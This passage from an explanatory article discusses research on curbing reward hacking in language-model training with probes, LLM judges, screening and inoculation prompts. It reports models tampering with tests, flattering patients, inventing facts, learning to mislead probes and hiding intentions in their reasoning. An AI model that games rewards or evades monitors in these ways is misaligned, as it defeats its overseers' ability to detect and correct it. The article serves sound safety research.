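A wrong answer earned only 0.5, so hacking still earned more than failing. Raising the penalty to 4 points would have lowered the average to −0.1, but each false alarm would then have taken away more reward.

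In one screening run, the probe flagged more than half of the attempts, and the few hacks it missed dominated the remaining attempts. For example, ten missed hacks are about 4% of a batch of 256 attempts. If the probe removes 200 of the other attempts, those ten make up about 18% of the remaining 56.

### Changing the prompt instead

The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which needs no detector. During training, the instructions encourage the model to exploit loopholes or tell it that only passing the tests matters. Developers then remove these instructions, in the hope that the model has learned to hack only when asked. After some runs the model rarely hacked, while after others it hacked almost all the time. The prompt that prevented hacking best also reduced honest performance the most.

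*Countdown-Code* (2026) compared similar methods on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to hack from examples before reinforcement learning began. Penalties and changed prompts both brought hacking below 20%. The prompts worked faster, but the penalties better preserved honest performance. When the researchers removed all the hacked examples from the earlier stage, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning and honest performance held up. This screening, done before the model had learned to hack, worked well partly because the researchers could tell exactly which examples were hacks.

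### What the follow-up changed

In the December experiment, the probe was trained on examples of this loophole and two similar ones, and the judge's instructions described ways of tampering with the tests. Developers often can't prepare detectors this well, because they don't know in advance which hack a model will find. So in the follow-up, Wong and colleagues used a probe trained on general examples of deception and a judge that was not told about the loophole. They also trained for 400 steps instead of 200 and ran each version ten times.

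| Question | December 2025 | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Does a penalty based on a probe work? | No run ended in hacking | Most runs ended in hacking |
| Is screening with a probe better? | No, one run in three ended in hacking | It kept the model from learning to mislead the probe, but some hacks still got through |
| Is screening with a judge better? | No, two runs in three ended in hacking | It had no advantage over a penalty |
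| Does the detector's accuracy matter? | More accurate detectors went with better programming | Accuracy before training was a poor guide |

Accuracy was a poor guide because the pattern of a detector's errors matters too. Simulated detectors with random errors and 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real detectors that were equally or more accurate before training. A model can learn which hacks a real detector tends to miss, but it can't predict random errors.

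With random errors, it is possible to work out when honesty pays. Suppose the model solves a share s of problems honestly, the detector is right with probability q, and the penalty is 3 points. Honest work then earns an average of 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − q), and hacking earns 3.5 − 3q. Honest work pays better if

$$q > 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

In the follow-up, the model started with a success rate of 20% on the hard set of problems and 49% on the easy set. At those rates, the detector has to be more than 90% accurate on the hard set and a little over 75% accurate on the easy set. Without a detector, all the runs on the hard set ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easy set. Easier problems also delayed hacking by an average of 70 steps.

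Wong and colleagues then varied how strongly the detector affected the reward. Low penalties and rare flags did not prevent hacking. Higher penalties and more frequent flags prevented it more often but also increased the pressure to mislead the detector. When the penalty was twice the reward for a correct program and rose with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed, with the model giving almost no correct answers.

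The follow-up added two tasks. In the first, the model answered patients' medical questions, each ending with a suggested diagnosis. It earned 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient when the patient was wrong. In the second, it wrote short biographies, and the reward counted detail twice. Without a detector, the model learned to flatter patients and invent facts. The share of biographical claims that a checker could confirm fell from 23% to 11%.

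The researchers applied what they had learned from the programming problems to these tasks. They used easier problems, made the detectors flag more attempts, and either screened out flagged attempts with a probe or penalised them with a more capable judge. In the medical task, the probe reduced flattery by 22.4 percentage points and the judge by 23.2, both to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biographies, the judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points, but the probe by only 9. That probe had caught 68% of hacks in a test before training, but only about 30% of those that appeared during training.

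Successive versions of this research have become more cautious. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an intermediate version with two tasks, reported that the best methods performed about as well as training without a loophole. The ICML abstract said that better designs had cut hacking from 70–100% to 0%. The November 2026 version claims a return to pre-training levels only for some methods. All these experiments used one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about, so larger models on messier tasks may behave differently.

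### Whether the detector stays informative

A detector can become less useful even if nobody changes it. Suppose it catches 90% of one type of hack and 10% of another. If 90 of every 100 hacks are the first type, it catches 82 of the 100. Training then favours the second type. If a caught hack earns −1 and a missed one earns +1, the first type earns an average of −0.8 and the second +0.8. Under screening, hacks of the second type are nine times as likely to stay in the training data. As the second type takes over, the detector's success rate falls from 82% towards 10%. The Blocker in *Road Runner* failed in a similar way when the bird began to die in an unfamiliar part of the screen.

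Screening slows this change but doesn't prevent it. But it may prevent a more serious problem, in which the model's internal activity changes so that the probe no longer reads it correctly. Wong and colleagues checked for this by running the probe on the same answers twice, once with the trained model's internal activity and once with the original model's. After training with a penalty, the probe's scores averaged 0.24 lower for the trained model, on a scale from 0 to 1. After screening, there was no such drop.

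A low hacking rate doesn't prove that the probe still works. When the researchers trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs and used it to assign penalties in new ones, it suppressed hacking, but its scores still drifted by 0.32. The drift matters because the changes in the model could also mislead other tools that read the model's internal activity.

As a precaution, developers can keep a second detector out of training and use it only as a final check. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* explains the advantage with an example. Suppose only 10% of attempts to train a safe model succeed, and a test is right 90% of the time. Out of 100 models, 9 safe ones and 9 unsafe ones would pass, so choosing a model that passes raises the chance of a safe one from 10% to 50%. If developers instead train a model to pass the test, it may learn to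 pass without becoming safe, and passing is then much weaker evidence of safety. The advantage also depends on the quality of the check. If only 1% of models are safe, and safe models are only twice as likely as unsafe ones to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being safe.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that developers should use some signals in training and hold others back, because almost any training objective already contains some information about whether a model is safe. The follow-up shows that keeping a useful signal in reserve can be hard. In three runs with penalties from one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%, even though the model had never trained against them. A reserve detector therefore has to make different mistakes from the one used in training, and choosing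 a different language model as the detector may not be enough.

Researchers have debated this most over models' written reasoning (the chain of thought), which developers can read for signs of cheating. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, found that adding a reasoning monitor to the reward could make models more capable and better behaved if the optimisation was light. Under stronger optimisation, the models learned to hide their intentions. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on that paper, concludes that developers should never train on a signal they need to detect misbehaviour. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run, not part of any production model, that put training pressure directly on the model's written reasoning. According to the passage, the share of reward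 hacks the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run.

Taken literally, the strict rule also forbids screening, because the detector decides which attempts the model learns from. No drift appeared under screening, which suggests that the rule may be too strict for probes. But the evidence comes from one small model that wrote no reasoning before its answers, so it doesn't show that screening based on written reasoning would be safe. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to monitor.

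### Unusual solutions flagged by mistake

A detector can also flag good work. If a careful programmer solves a problem correctly and adds some tests, a detector that looks for tampering could wrongly flag this as a hack. An honest solution is probably most at risk when it looks unlike the honest examples used to build the detector.

In the example with four attempts, suppose the flagged attempt is actually an unusual but correct solution. With no detector, it stands 0.25 above the average and becomes more likely. Under the penalty, it stands 1.25 below, so the model learns to avoid it. Under screening, the model learns nothing from it. More generally, if the detector flags a correct method a share f of the time, the penalty makes its average reward

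$$(1-f) \times 1 + f \times (-1) = 1 - 2f$$

Once the detector flags the method more than half the time, the method gets less reward than failing does. Under screening, unflagged uses still count as successes, so the model can keep learning the method, but more slowly. But if the detector flags every use, the method gets no reinforcement, and methods that do will probably replace it.

Detectors that catch more hacks usually flag more honest work too. Here are the error rates of the general deception probe on the programming task, at three levels of sensitivity.

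| Intended rate of false alarms | Actual rate of false alarms | Hacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% |

The researchers had set the intended rates on different data, so a developer who expected to lose one honest attempt in ten could have lost four. These losses matter most on hard problems. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 contains at least one success about 15% of the time. If the detector discards 39.7% of successes, only about 9% of groups still contain one. In most of the other groups, every remaining attempt has failed, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

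Such losses did little harm in the medical task. The improved probe flagged 48% of honest answers in testing, yet the model's final accuracy was only 1.2 percentage points lower than without a detector. Many of the discarded answers probably resembled others that stayed in, so the model could learn the same things from those. The harm may be greater in other tasks. In the biographies, the best judge almost eliminated hacking, but the checker could confirm only 32% of the model's claims, compared with 49% for a model trained without the loophole. The judge's mistakes may not explain all of that gap, since the reward still counted detail twice.

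An average can also hide the loss of a rare method. Suppose 2% of correct solutions use an unusual approach and the detector flags all of them. The overall rate of false alarms rises by at most two points, and the model may still solve nearly as many problems in other ways. Wong and colleagues measured how many problems the models solved, not how varied the solutions were, so their results don't show whether this happened.

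Screening makes such a loss easier to investigate than a hard filter would. The model can finish the attempt, so developers have the whole solution and its result, not just a record that something was blocked. They can run a sample of flagged programs against tests that the model can't alter, and return the correct ones to training. They need to do this early, because a method that never receives reinforcement may become too rare to appear in the sample.
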